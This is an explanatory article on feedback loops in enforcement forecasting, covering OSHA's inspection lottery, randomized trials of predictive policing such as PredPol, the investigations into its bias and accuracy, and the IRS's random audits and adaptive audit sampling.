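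Hardt's most optimistic result concerns positive feedback, where a higher forecast raises the recorded outcome. Detection works this way because a higher forecast brings more inspectors, who find more violations. Suppose two sites have stable signals of 0.02 and 0.03, and 0.9 of any forecast is added to the recorded violations. With repeated retraining, the forecasts settle at 0.20 and 0.30. Both are ten times too high, but the sites are still in the right order and proportion. If an agency only needs the order, it can recover the ranking by rescaling its scores to a fixed overall size after every round, however strong the positive feedback is.

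This is consistent with the runaway result for the urn because the two rest on different assumptions. Hardt assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. An agency that inspects only the top of its list breaks that assumption, since the sites at the bottom supply no new results. A stable signal can also be wrong. If victims in one district always report less crime than victims elsewhere, as in Bogotá, retraining would preserve that gap because it does not depend on the forecast.

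### A good forecast can look wrong

In the worked example, the first forecast is 30%, which is exactly the violation rate without inspections. Inspections prevent half of those violations, so only 15% of sites violate. An analyst who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two. If the regulator "corrects" the model and cuts inspections to match, violations rise to 22.5%.

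Fybish and Susnjak note that when hospital staff are warned that a patient will soon be readmitted, they may arrange care that keeps the patient at home, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A prediction that a patient will die can come true because it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

In enforcement, a forecast usually confirms itself by affecting how many violations are detected. Suppose two factories each break the rules on 40% of days, but the model forecasts 36% for one and 20% for the other. The regulator therefore sends a thorough team to the first, which catches 90% of violations, and a hurried team to the second, which catches half. The recorded rates are then 36% and 20%, matching the forecasts, even though both factories break the rules equally often.

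Better statistical tests do not necessarily solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a method for building forecasts that influence the data they predict, yet that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such forecasts are worth having. The factory example suggests that they may not be useful to an inspectorate.

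An accurate forecast can still mislead. At the stable point of the worked example, the regulator forecasts that 20% of sites will violate, and 20% do. A finance ministry could mistake this for the rate without inspections and abolish them, and the rate would rise to 30%.

The mistake is worse when sites respond differently. Suppose 40% of chemical plants would violate the rules without inspections, and each percentage point of forecast risk prompts enough inspections to cut that rate by 0.9 points. For warehouses, suppose the rate without inspections is 30% and each point of forecast risk cuts it by only 0.1 points. After retraining, the violation rate settles at 21% for plants and 27% for warehouses. The plants look safer only because inspections work better there. A regulator that moved its inspectors to the warehouses would be taking them away from the sites where they prevent the most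 violations.

### Can targeting the riskiest add violations?

In *Against Prediction* (2007), Bernard Harcourt turned this into a general objection to targeting by risk. Forecasts identify the people or sites most likely to break the rules, but preventing the most violations depends on how much behaviour changes in response to enforcement. If the high-risk group responds less than others, moving enforcement towards it can increase the total number of violations.

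Suppose each inspection in a low-risk group prevents 0.6 violations, including those by neighbours who hear about it, and each inspection in a high-risk group prevents 0.2. If an agency moves 100 inspections from the low-risk group to the high-risk group, it prevents 20 more violations in the high-risk group but 60 fewer in the low-risk group, so total violations rise by 40. If 10% of low-risk sites and 30% of high-risk sites are in violation when an inspector arrives, those 100 inspections now find 30 violations instead of 10, so the agency's statistics improve. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in a review of the book that searches can become much more successful while overall crime rises just as dramatically. He adds that because the majority group is larger, even a small increase in its offending can outweigh a fall in the minority's.

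In *Minority Report*, a 2011 post on the legal blog Balkinization, Harcourt argued that even if punishment does not deter crime, profiling still increases it by damaging the jobs, families and social lives of the people it singles out.

One difficulty with the argument is that it requires the high-risk group to respond much less to inspections than the low-risk group. Economists measure responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage fall in violations for each 1% increase in inspections. The number of violations an extra inspection prevents is the elasticity multiplied by violations per inspection, and a high-risk group has more violations to prevent. If the agency currently inspects both groups at the same rate and the high-risk group violates three times as often, the high-risk group must be less than a third as elastic for targeting it to backfire. The numbers above require it to be one-ninth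 as elastic.

*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), an economists' response to the book, also objects to its conclusion and defends profiling as always efficient if agencies implement it properly. That seems right if "properly" means sending inspectors where they prevent the most violations, since in Harcourt's example such an agency would keep its inspections in the low-risk group. But much of his point still stands, because agencies mostly rank by predicted risk and rarely know how each group responds to inspections.

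The sociologist Peter Moskos finds the argument intriguing "more as theory than as practice". Harcourt concedes in *Against Prediction* that the data on American police searches measure neither how much different groups offend nor how much their offending responds to policing, so the data can't show whether profiling raises or lowers crime. Better evidence comes from workplace safety, where a regulator ran a lottery.

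### A lottery for safety inspections

Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's main programme of planned inspections, Site-Specific Targeting, used an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. The roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, OSHA's software picked workplaces from that list at random.

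*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare 6,977 cases in which the software randomly assigned a workplace to inspection with 9,164 in which it did not. The outcome is serious injuries, meaning those that keep a worker off the job. Employers must record these whether or not an inspector visits, so the researchers had results for most workplaces in both groups.

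Assignment to inspection reduced serious injuries by about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. This understates the effect of an inspection itself, because after four years OSHA had inspected only 78% of the assigned workplaces and had also inspected 28% of the others. Adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They value that at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

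The foundation that funded the research is more cautious. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, injuries fell 4% among inspected workplaces, or 0.8 injuries per inspection (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The estimate is deliberately conservative because it ignores later inspections of lottery losers. At the researchers' estimate of about $53,500 per serious injury, preventing 0.8 injuries would still be worth around $43,000, about twelve times the cost of an inspection.

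An inspection could also change how an employer records injuries. Better record-keeping would hide some of the inspection's benefit, and concealing injuries would exaggerate it. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, and the estimated effect rose slightly to 4%.

They then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections but a different targeting rule. They repeatedly split the lottery sample in half at random, trained models on one half and checked them on the other. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another estimated how many an inspection would prevent. Both used information such as industry, size, past injuries and complaints. The 2024 Conversable Economist blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* quotes the results.

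| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rates two years earlier, then a lottery (actual) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of inspection | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the researchers' summary of their work, estimates that better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade. But most of the gain is available without machine learning. Conversable Economist explains that a longer record helps so much because injury rates vary from year to year, so a rule that looks at one year catches workplaces that had one terrible accident and have already fixed the cause. Size probably matters too, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker while the prediction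 model ranked them by number of injuries, and the same percentage fall prevents more injuries at a large site.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to Harcourt's question. If the workplaces with the most injuries were much less responsive to inspections, targeting them would have done far worse than targeting the largest effects, but the two rules did almost equally well. In a separate test on the 2007–2010 lists, targeting by predicted injuries did better, preventing about 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year per assigned workplace against 0.6 to 0.7 for targeting by estimated effects, though the margins of error overlap. Forecasts of injuries are also easier to check than forecasts of effects, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

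Harcourt's argument concerns the people whom enforcement leaves alone, so this does not yet answer it. Johnson and colleagues tested whether workplaces become careless when they are less likely to be inspected. Workplaces with injury rates just above the primary cut-off for the lists had a chance of inspection 31 percentage points higher than those just below it. Among workplaces that were not inspected, the estimated difference in later injuries between the two groups was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.06, so the test could have missed a change of up to about 12%. Two similar tests at the secondary cut-off also found no clear difference. The researchers conclude that changing the targeting rule would have little effect on workplaces that inspectors do not visit.

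This may not hold elsewhere. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and it based the cut-offs on injuries from two years earlier and usually changed them every year. Managers could therefore hardly respond to the threat of inspection, which also makes it unsurprising that the researchers found no sign of employers underreporting injuries to stay below the cut-off. Under a fixed, public rule, managers could do both, and low-risk workplaces could learn that they will never be inspected. All the workplaces in the test also had fairly high injury rates, so the results provide little evidence about the safest ones.

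Some of OSHA's later criteria guard directly against false reporting. The programme's criteria for selecting workplaces from 2021–2023 data include high and rising injury rates, but OSHA can also choose workplaces whose rates are markedly below their industry's average or that sent in no figures (Claims Journal, 2025).

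## What happened when police followed the forecasts?

Lotteries like OSHA's are rare in policing. Researchers have run three randomised trials of patrols guided by crime forecasts, in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia. All three tested whether the patrols reduced crime. None measured the feedback loop directly, but their records contain some clues about it.

### Los Angeles and Kent

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known trial, which tested the model behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, an algorithm and a human crime analyst each produced a map for each shift, marking the twenty boxes, 150 metres square, where burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars seemed most likely. A random draw decided which map officers would carry for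 the next 24 hours. The two maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Commanders asked officers to spend spare time in the boxes and left the tactics to them. The divisions' test periods overlapped and totalled 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

The algorithm predicted crime more accurately than the analyst. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of the target crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers carried the analyst's map, and 2.1% fell inside the analyst's boxes on days when officers carried the algorithm's map. Kent Police, in England, tested accuracy without sending patrols to either set of boxes. Over 58 days, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and the analyst's contained 6.8%. In Sevenoaks the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. The boxes covered about 0.1% of the land in each area.

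The effect on crime is much less certain. Mohler and colleagues compared each division's daily crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1% to 14%. On analyst days, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant.

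The difference between the algorithm and the analysts was not statistically significant, although CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluated programmes, describes it as significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, concede that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Brantingham and Mohler also co-authored the original trial.

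The 7.4% figure has another weakness. The random draw determined which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They had more time to go there on days with fewer calls, so quiet days may have led to longer patrols, rather than longer patrols reducing crime. Comparing algorithm days with analyst days avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in crime. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. These counts don't show a benefit, though they are too noisy to rule out a modest one.

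The paper discloses that five of its seven authors had a stake in the product. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisors. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper projects that the algorithm would save Los Angeles $17 million a year compared with no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save about $8 million.

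### Shreveport

A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closer to isolating the value of a forecast (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, RAND, 2014). Three districts received maps from the police department's own statistical model, which showed the blocks likely to have a property crime in the next month. Three matched districts, chosen at random, used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations.

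Property crime over seven months of 2012 was lower than in the same months of 2011 by about 40 offences per district in the forecast group and about 24 in the other group. The difference of 16 was not statistically significant, but the trial had only six districts and could not have detected anything but a large effect.

Effort was also uneven. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to keep tactics consistent, and the hours officers worked on the programme fell by more than 60% between the start and the end. In the first four months, property crime in two districts under one commander fell significantly, by 35% relative to their comparison districts. Officers there had put in far more hours than those in the third district, and had gone back to question neighbours after each burglary. RAND treats this result as worth following up, since it is impossible to separate the effect of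 the map from that of the tactics or the extra hours using one commander's results.

### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ways for officers to use forecasts in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*. They used HunchLab, the rival program made by Azavea, and declare no financial interest in it. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast boxes at the start of their shift. The second group also assigned a marked car to the boxes, and the third an unmarked car. The fourth policed as usual, without access to the software. The researchers studied property crime for three months in summer 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter.

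In districts with marked cars, property crime in and around the boxes was 31% lower than in the control districts (p = 0.21), with a plausible range from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. In the eight hours after the patrols ended, the chance of a property crime was about 40% lower (p = 0.07). Unmarked cars had no clear effect. Neither did telling officers about the boxes, which matters because many forces used forecasts in just that way, as a suggestion for officers with time to spare. Violent crime was higher in all three patrol groups, but the numbers were so small that the difference is probably not meaningful.

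Even if the 31% reduction is real, the patrols prevented few crimes. The five control districts had 68 property crimes in their forecast areas over 90 days, so a 31% cut would have prevented about 21, or four in each district. Each district's car patrolled eight hours a day, which comes to roughly 170 hours of car time per crime prevented, not counting any benefit after the shift. The Los Angeles estimate implies about 17 hours per crime prevented, but it counts crime across the whole division and may be inflated by the quiet days.

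### Too few crimes to count

All these trials had limited statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Forecasts are meant to pick out small places for short periods, and very little crime happens in any one block in eight hours. In Philadelphia's control districts, 40% of shifts had no property crime anywhere in the district.

Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so a control area that expects 68 crimes could easily have 60 or 76 by chance. A fall in crime has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two groups for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies this rule to the trials.

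| Difference to detect | Crimes needed in each group | Crimes the trial had |
|---|---|---|
| 31% fewer property crimes (Philadelphia) | about 140 | 68 in the control areas |
| 31% fewer violent crimes (Philadelphia) | about 140 | 24 in the control areas |
| 7.4% reduction against 3.5% (Los Angeles, algorithm against analysts) | about 9,700 | about 2,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the groups differ only by chance. Philadelphia's control areas had from 8 to 22 property crimes each, and such differences make a real effect harder to detect. The Los Angeles trial would have had to run for nearly six years, instead of 14 months, to compare the two maps properly.

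Running a trial in a bigger city does not solve the problem of low statistical power. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) point out that Philadelphia, where the trial took place, already had a higher property crime rate than Chicago or Los Angeles. Of the four alternative designs they examined, only one had acceptable power. It used larger patrol areas, which contain more crime but also bring more residents under scrutiny and give up the precision that software companies were selling.

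### What a forecast adds to a map

Ordinary hotspot policing, which concentrates officers in places with a lot of past crime, has much better evidence behind it. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 80% of police interventions at hotspots brought noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. An earlier Philadelphia experiment ranked hotspots using only a weighted count of three years of crimes, then sent officers on foot to 60 of them for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Crime there was 23% lower than in 60 similar hotspots.

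Those trials compared extra policing with normal policing, whereas the Los Angeles and Shreveport trials compared two ways of choosing where the extra policing goes. The second comparison is the one that tests the value of a forecast, and any benefit it finds is bound to be smaller. If patrols cut crime by a fifth in the places they target, a map that captures 5% of a city's crime can reduce the total by 1%. A map that captures twice as much crime can reduce the total by only one more percentage point.

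The forecasts also changed little from day to day, although Mohler and colleagues designed their trial around hotspots that move daily. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after a month. Only 27% of the analyst's boxes stayed in place for a day, because analysts in Los Angeles followed the latest crimes. Much of the algorithm's advantage may come from using a year of records. The analyst it beat looked at the past week or so, and the maps it beat covered three or seven days. The trial did not include the obvious comparison, a plain map of the past year's crime. In the Baltimore simulation, such a map beat PredPol's model by the end in most settings.

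In Shreveport the forecast blocks hardly changed from month to month either. Officers shown a new map said they already knew where the hotspots were, and they thought the real gains came from talking to residents. RAND suggests the maps could help officers who are new to an area, but doubts a forecast is needed where a map of past crimes exists. Taylor and Ratcliffe quote a 2018 review by the US National Academies, which found too little rigorous evidence for firm conclusions about crime prediction software and had difficulty telling it apart from hotspot policing.

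### Who was arrested in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm changed whom the police arrested, comparing arrests of Black, Latino and white people on algorithm days and analyst days. Across the three divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.70), and the total number of arrests was about the same.

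Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm, not the analyst, chose them. They rose from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood after an adjustment for the number of days, and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between the analyst's and the algorithm's boxes (p = 0.40), but the numbers are small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. That gap could be due to chance, but a true gap of 15 points would also be consistent with the data.

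Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about equal under both maps in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%). This adjustment has two weaknesses. First, they count 714 crimes in Foothill's algorithm boxes, while the original trial recorded only 22 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars there. Other offences could not plausibly explain so large a gap in such a small area, so the 714 probably includes crimes from times when the boxes were not active. Second, if officers record more crime where they patrol, dividing by recorded crime hides part of the effect they were testing for.

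The study shows that for these offences, over a few months, replacing an analyst's map with an algorithm's did not noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests. The results don't establish whether that mix was fair to begin with, a limitation stated in the paper. The study also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial provides even less evidence about the feedback loop. The researchers randomised days, so both kinds of patrol fed the same crime database, which the algorithm read every morning. If Monday's patrols distorted the records, Tuesday's forecast would have been affected whichever map officers carried, so the loop would not appear as a difference between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm also used only burglaries and thefts, which are mostly reported incidents, so the doubled arrests did not enter its forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues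 warn that the result may not hold for systems that use arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion. The manuscript does not mention that two of its three authors co-founded PredPol.

### Who lived in the boxes

PredPol's routine use was harder to study than supervised trials until the company left its forecasts on an unsecured server. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million of these forecasts. The reporters estimate that between 2018 and 2021 the software could have influenced patrols affecting more than one in 33 US residents.

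Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and richer, and many went years without any. Those with the most predictions were more likely to have Black and Latino residents and families poor enough for subsidised school lunches. In the 11 cities where the reporters obtained arrest records, arrest rates were generally high in places with many predictions, which suggests that the software mostly sent officers to areas they already patrolled.

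PredPol objected that the analysis relied on reports found on the internet, but accepted that they appeared to be its own. It also said its forecasts used crimes reported by victims. The founders had tested a version that spread patrols more evenly between racial groups, and it was less accurate. The company told the reporters it had not adopted that version because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

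This reply is partly convincing. If a poor neighbourhood has more burglaries, an accurate map will mark it more often, and The Markup had no measure of crime that did not come from the police. But victims' reports can also be biased. Akpinar and colleagues' results for Bogotá show that differences in reporting can substantially change where the boxes fall. A neighbourhood can go years without a prediction because it is safe or because people there seldom call the police.

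### How often the boxes were right

The second investigation, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), tested forecasts that PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. The reporters examined 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type later reported to police.

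Geolitica maintains that patrols sent to its boxes make crime there less likely, so a prevented crime would look like a wrong forecast. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore excluded every box that an officer had visited. This required a record of where officers went, and only Plainfield supplied one that covered a long enough period.

The method is sound if officers chose boxes without regard to risk. If they tended to visit the riskiest ones, the remaining boxes were safer than average and the test understated the software's accuracy. A Plainfield police captain told the reporters that the force had hardly used the software, so this bias was probably small.

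Most forecasts of this kind will be wrong even when the model is good, so Plainfield's success rate of under half a percent does not by itself show that the model was bad. The Los Angeles trial, which PredPol's founders regarded as a success, put about 8,700 algorithm boxes on officers' maps, and 81 target crimes occurred inside them, a success rate of about 0.9%. A box drawn at random in Southwest would have contained a target crime on roughly 0.3% of shifts, so the algorithm was three to four times better than chance and still wrong about 99% of the time. Plainfield's rate was perhaps half that of Los Angeles, but the raw figure is not enough to compare it with chance. In both cities, an officer who followed the map would almost always have found no target crime.

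### Why police dropped PredPol

PredPol grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and The Markup dates its release to 2011. It was reportedly among the most widely used programs of its kind. Customers began to drop it before the evidence of bias was published, and most of them complained that they saw no benefit.

Kent Police gave up the software in 2018 after about five years. A senior officer said it was good at predicting where crime would happen, but the force had found it hard to show that it reduced crime. Palo Alto, in California, ended a three-year trial because the police got no value from it. In Los Angeles, campaigners had argued for years that the programme was used to justify heavier policing of Black and Latino areas. The police department's inspector general reviewed it in 2019 and could not determine whether it had reduced crime, partly because the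 records of officers' time in the forecast boxes were unreliable. The police chief ended the programme in April 2020, citing budget pressure from the pandemic. Two months later Santa Cruz, one of the first customers, banned predictive policing.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over some of its patents and customers. It had bought HunchLab in 2018, when it was still called ShotSpotter, so the technology tested in Los Angeles and in Philadelphia ended up under one owner. SoundThinking turned HunchLab into a patrol management product, now called ResourceRouter, which directs officers to places and records how long they stay.

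Forecasting has therefore become part of larger systems, so its use is hard to count. In *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, Watford (2026) lists predictive models among the tools that American police have used for years, along with licence plate readers and facial recognition. The growth she describes is in software that drafts reports and searches video. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank, still considers place-based forecasts promising, provided that police check that they work.

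The main national tool in the UK is the hexagon map, which relies on past offences. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate possible uses of AI. All three groups that assessed hotspot mapping rated it medium risk, which means forces should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Outsiders would find it difficult to make such checks, because British police forces had published only two records in the government's register of algorithmic tools as of 2025.

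### Has the loop run away in practice?

No published study appears to have shown runaway feedback in a live police system, as opposed to a simulation.

The field evidence shows parts of a feedback loop. Patrols in Los Angeles made more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, and the algorithm kept returning to the same places. But a stable hotspot would produce the same repeated forecasts without a loop, and the model did not use arrest data. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes captured 4.7% of target crimes when officers carried the other map and 3.9% when they patrolled the boxes. A runaway loop would have raised that share. The fall is consistent with deterrence, but it amounts to eight crimes and could easily be chance.

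Shreveport met more of the conditions for a feedback loop. Its model forecast property crime from juvenile arrests and calls about disorder, as well as past property crime. In one of the three forecast districts, officers in the marked blocks concentrated on drugs and truancy, so they may have been generating the kind of record that raised a block's forecast risk. The evaluation did not test for a feedback loop, which would have been hard to detect over seven months of declining police effort.

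The lack of observed cases is weak evidence that the loop is harmless, because hardly anyone could have observed one. A researcher would need several years of forecasts, a log of where officers went, and records that separate discovered from reported incidents. The trials were too short, and most forces had no patrol log to share. Cities may also have been protected from the feedback because officers who ignore a predicted area add nothing to its record, and several of PredPol's customers seem to have ignored the forecasts most of the time. A system that assigns patrols automatically and logs compliance would remove that protection, but it would also produce the data needed to see whether the feedback escalates.

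## How do tax authorities find out what their audits miss?

PredPol's customers rarely knew what was happening in the places its forecasts left out. To learn what its targeted audits miss, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) spends money each year auditing randomly chosen tax returns, including many that look honest. It uses the results to decide which other returns to audit. The IRS has more experience with this kind of exploration than most enforcement agencies.

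### How the IRS picks a return

The IRS audits very few of the returns it receives. It audited 0.9% of individual returns for tax year 2010 but only 0.25% for 2019, according to *Tax Compliance* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal 2022 the IRS closed about 626,000 audits of individuals, 85% of them by post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. Postal audits usually cover only one or a few items on the return.

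The IRS rarely needs audits to check wages, because employers report them too. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) cites an IRS estimate that people misreport about 1% of income when someone else reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when others report little or none of it, as with many self-employed people.

Since 1969, the IRS has used a risk score called DIF, short for discriminant function, to choose returns to audit. Statisticians take returns that the IRS has already audited and work out which combination of entries best separates those that needed a significant correction from the rest. A computer scores new returns with the same formula, and staff start with the highest scores. The IRS also selects returns in several other ways. In fiscal 2023, DIF accounted for about 29% of closed field audits, in which an examiner usually meets the taxpayer, and the share varies widely from year to year.

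Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS fits DIF only to the results of its random audits, not its ordinary ones. So if the IRS audits many restaurant owners this year and finds errors, restaurant owners' scores do not rise next year as a result. In the urn model, ordinary audits add no balls. This breaks the feedback loop, but it also means that the quality of the random sample limits the quality of the scores.

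### The random sample

The IRS conducts its random audits through the National Research Program (NRP). It sorts returns into groups by reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then selects returns at random within each group. It samples some groups more heavily than others and weights the results to correct for this. NRP examiners check each return almost line by line.

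The IRS uses the results to update DIF and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 was $496 billion a year, or 15% of the tax due. The sample behind these figures has shrunk a great deal, according to GAO data.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First NRP sample |
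| 2006 | 12,800 | The IRS began pooling three years of data |
| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 | Little |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut to save money |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | New minimum size |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen the old way, half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI method only, and a pandemic backlog |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI method only |

The IRS attributes the cuts to declining resources. The sample of 4,000 returns equals well under 1% of the audits the IRS closes in a year.

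Taxpayers bear much of the burden of these audits. The Taxpayer Advocate Service is an independent office within the IRS. Its *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) calls the people in the sample "guinea pigs", who go through a thorough audit to help the IRS do its job better, even if they did nothing wrong.

This complaint has ended random audits before. In 1995 a congressional hearing criticised the NRP's predecessor, and a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the people it audited. Congress did not adopt the credit, and the IRS stopped the audits under pressure. It could then no longer update its selection formulas. The Taxpayer Advocate Service believes that a larger number of honest taxpayers were probably audited as a result and that audits brought in less money, though it gives no figures. The NRP's first findings came from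 the first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service now wants the IRS to compensate people whose NRP audit ends with no change. It also suggests waiving any extra tax the audit uncovers, except in cases of fraud, partly because people might be more open with examiners if they would not owe more as a result. Even paying $3,000 to everyone in a sample of 4,000 would cost only $12 million a year. A waiver could cost more but might produce better data.

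### What a thorough audit still misses

Random audits let the IRS learn about returns it would not otherwise have audited, but they do not reveal unpaid tax that the examiner fails to find.

The IRS tries to estimate what its audits miss by comparing examiners. If some examiners consistently find more unreported income than others on similar returns, the others have probably missed some. The IRS raises the results to what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. This adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals fail to report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For people who run their own small businesses, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

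GAO found that the IRS had never looked into why its examiners miss so much, and that managers in the division that carries out the audits had not heard of the adjustment for missed errors. The estimate could be too low if every examiner misses a certain kind of evasion, or too high if the "best" examiner reports errors that don't exist, because the adjustment multiplies them. The IRS isn't allowed to audit the same person twice to check.

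In one useful IRS test, the usual NRP examiners and a team that specialises in the very rich each picked out the issues they would examine in a sample of returns with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally picked different issues. The adjustment for undetected income adds money to the national total but cannot identify the returns it is missing from, so a targeting score based on NRP audits probably understates risk wherever the examiners are weak.

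### One set of audits for two purposes

The IRS runs two separate systems, random audits to measure unpaid tax and targeted audits to collect it. Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS researchers, tested whether a single set of audits could do both. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, has six steps:

1. Fit a model to past audit results and use it to predict how much extra tax an audit of each new return would find. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
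2. Audit a chosen number of the returns with the highest predictions.
3. Pass the other predictions through a curve whose steepness the agency can set. A steep curve puts nearly all the weight on the riskiest returns, and a flat one treats all returns almost alike.
4. Sort the returns into bins with similar scores, and give each bin a probability in proportion to its average score.
5. For each remaining audit, draw a bin using those probabilities, then draw a return at random from that bin.
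6. When the results come in, estimate the average unpaid tax across all returns, add the results to the training data, refit the model and start again.

The estimate in the last step is

average unpaid tax = (1 / Σw) × Σ (w × r / p)

The first sum covers all returns and the second only the audited ones. r is the extra tax an audit found, p is the probability that the method would pick that return, and w is the number of taxpayers the return represents. Dividing by p corrects for the method picking risky returns more often.

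Suppose there are 1,000 returns, 100 in a high-risk bin and 900 in a low-risk bin, and each audit has a 0.8 probability of being drawn from the high-risk bin and a 0.2 probability of being drawn from the low-risk bin. Of 50 audits, about 40 fall in the high-risk bin and find an average of $10,000, and about ten fall in the low-risk bin and find an average of $500. The average across the 50 audits is $8,100, which is far too high for the whole population. But each high-risk return had a 40% chance of an audit, so its result counts 2.5 times, and each low-risk return had a one in 90 chance, so its result counts 90 times. The weighted total is $1 million plus $450,000, which gives the correct average of $1,450 per return.

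Luck heavily affects the estimate. If one of the ten low-risk audits found $50,000, that result would count 90 times and roughly quadruple the estimate. Tax authorities can limit this by guaranteeing every bin a minimum share of the audits, though they give up some revenue by doing so.

Henderson and colleagues tested it on NRP audits from 2006 to 2014. Examiners had already audited all these returns, so the researchers knew what an audit of any of them would find. They treated each year's sample of more than 10,000 returns as the whole population, allowed each method 600 audits a year, and delayed the results by a year, as happens in practice. All the methods began with two years of random audits. The table compares the methods over the nine years, averaged over 20 runs. It counts an audit as no-change if it found less than $200.

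| Method | Tax found | No-change rate | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only ("greedy") | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
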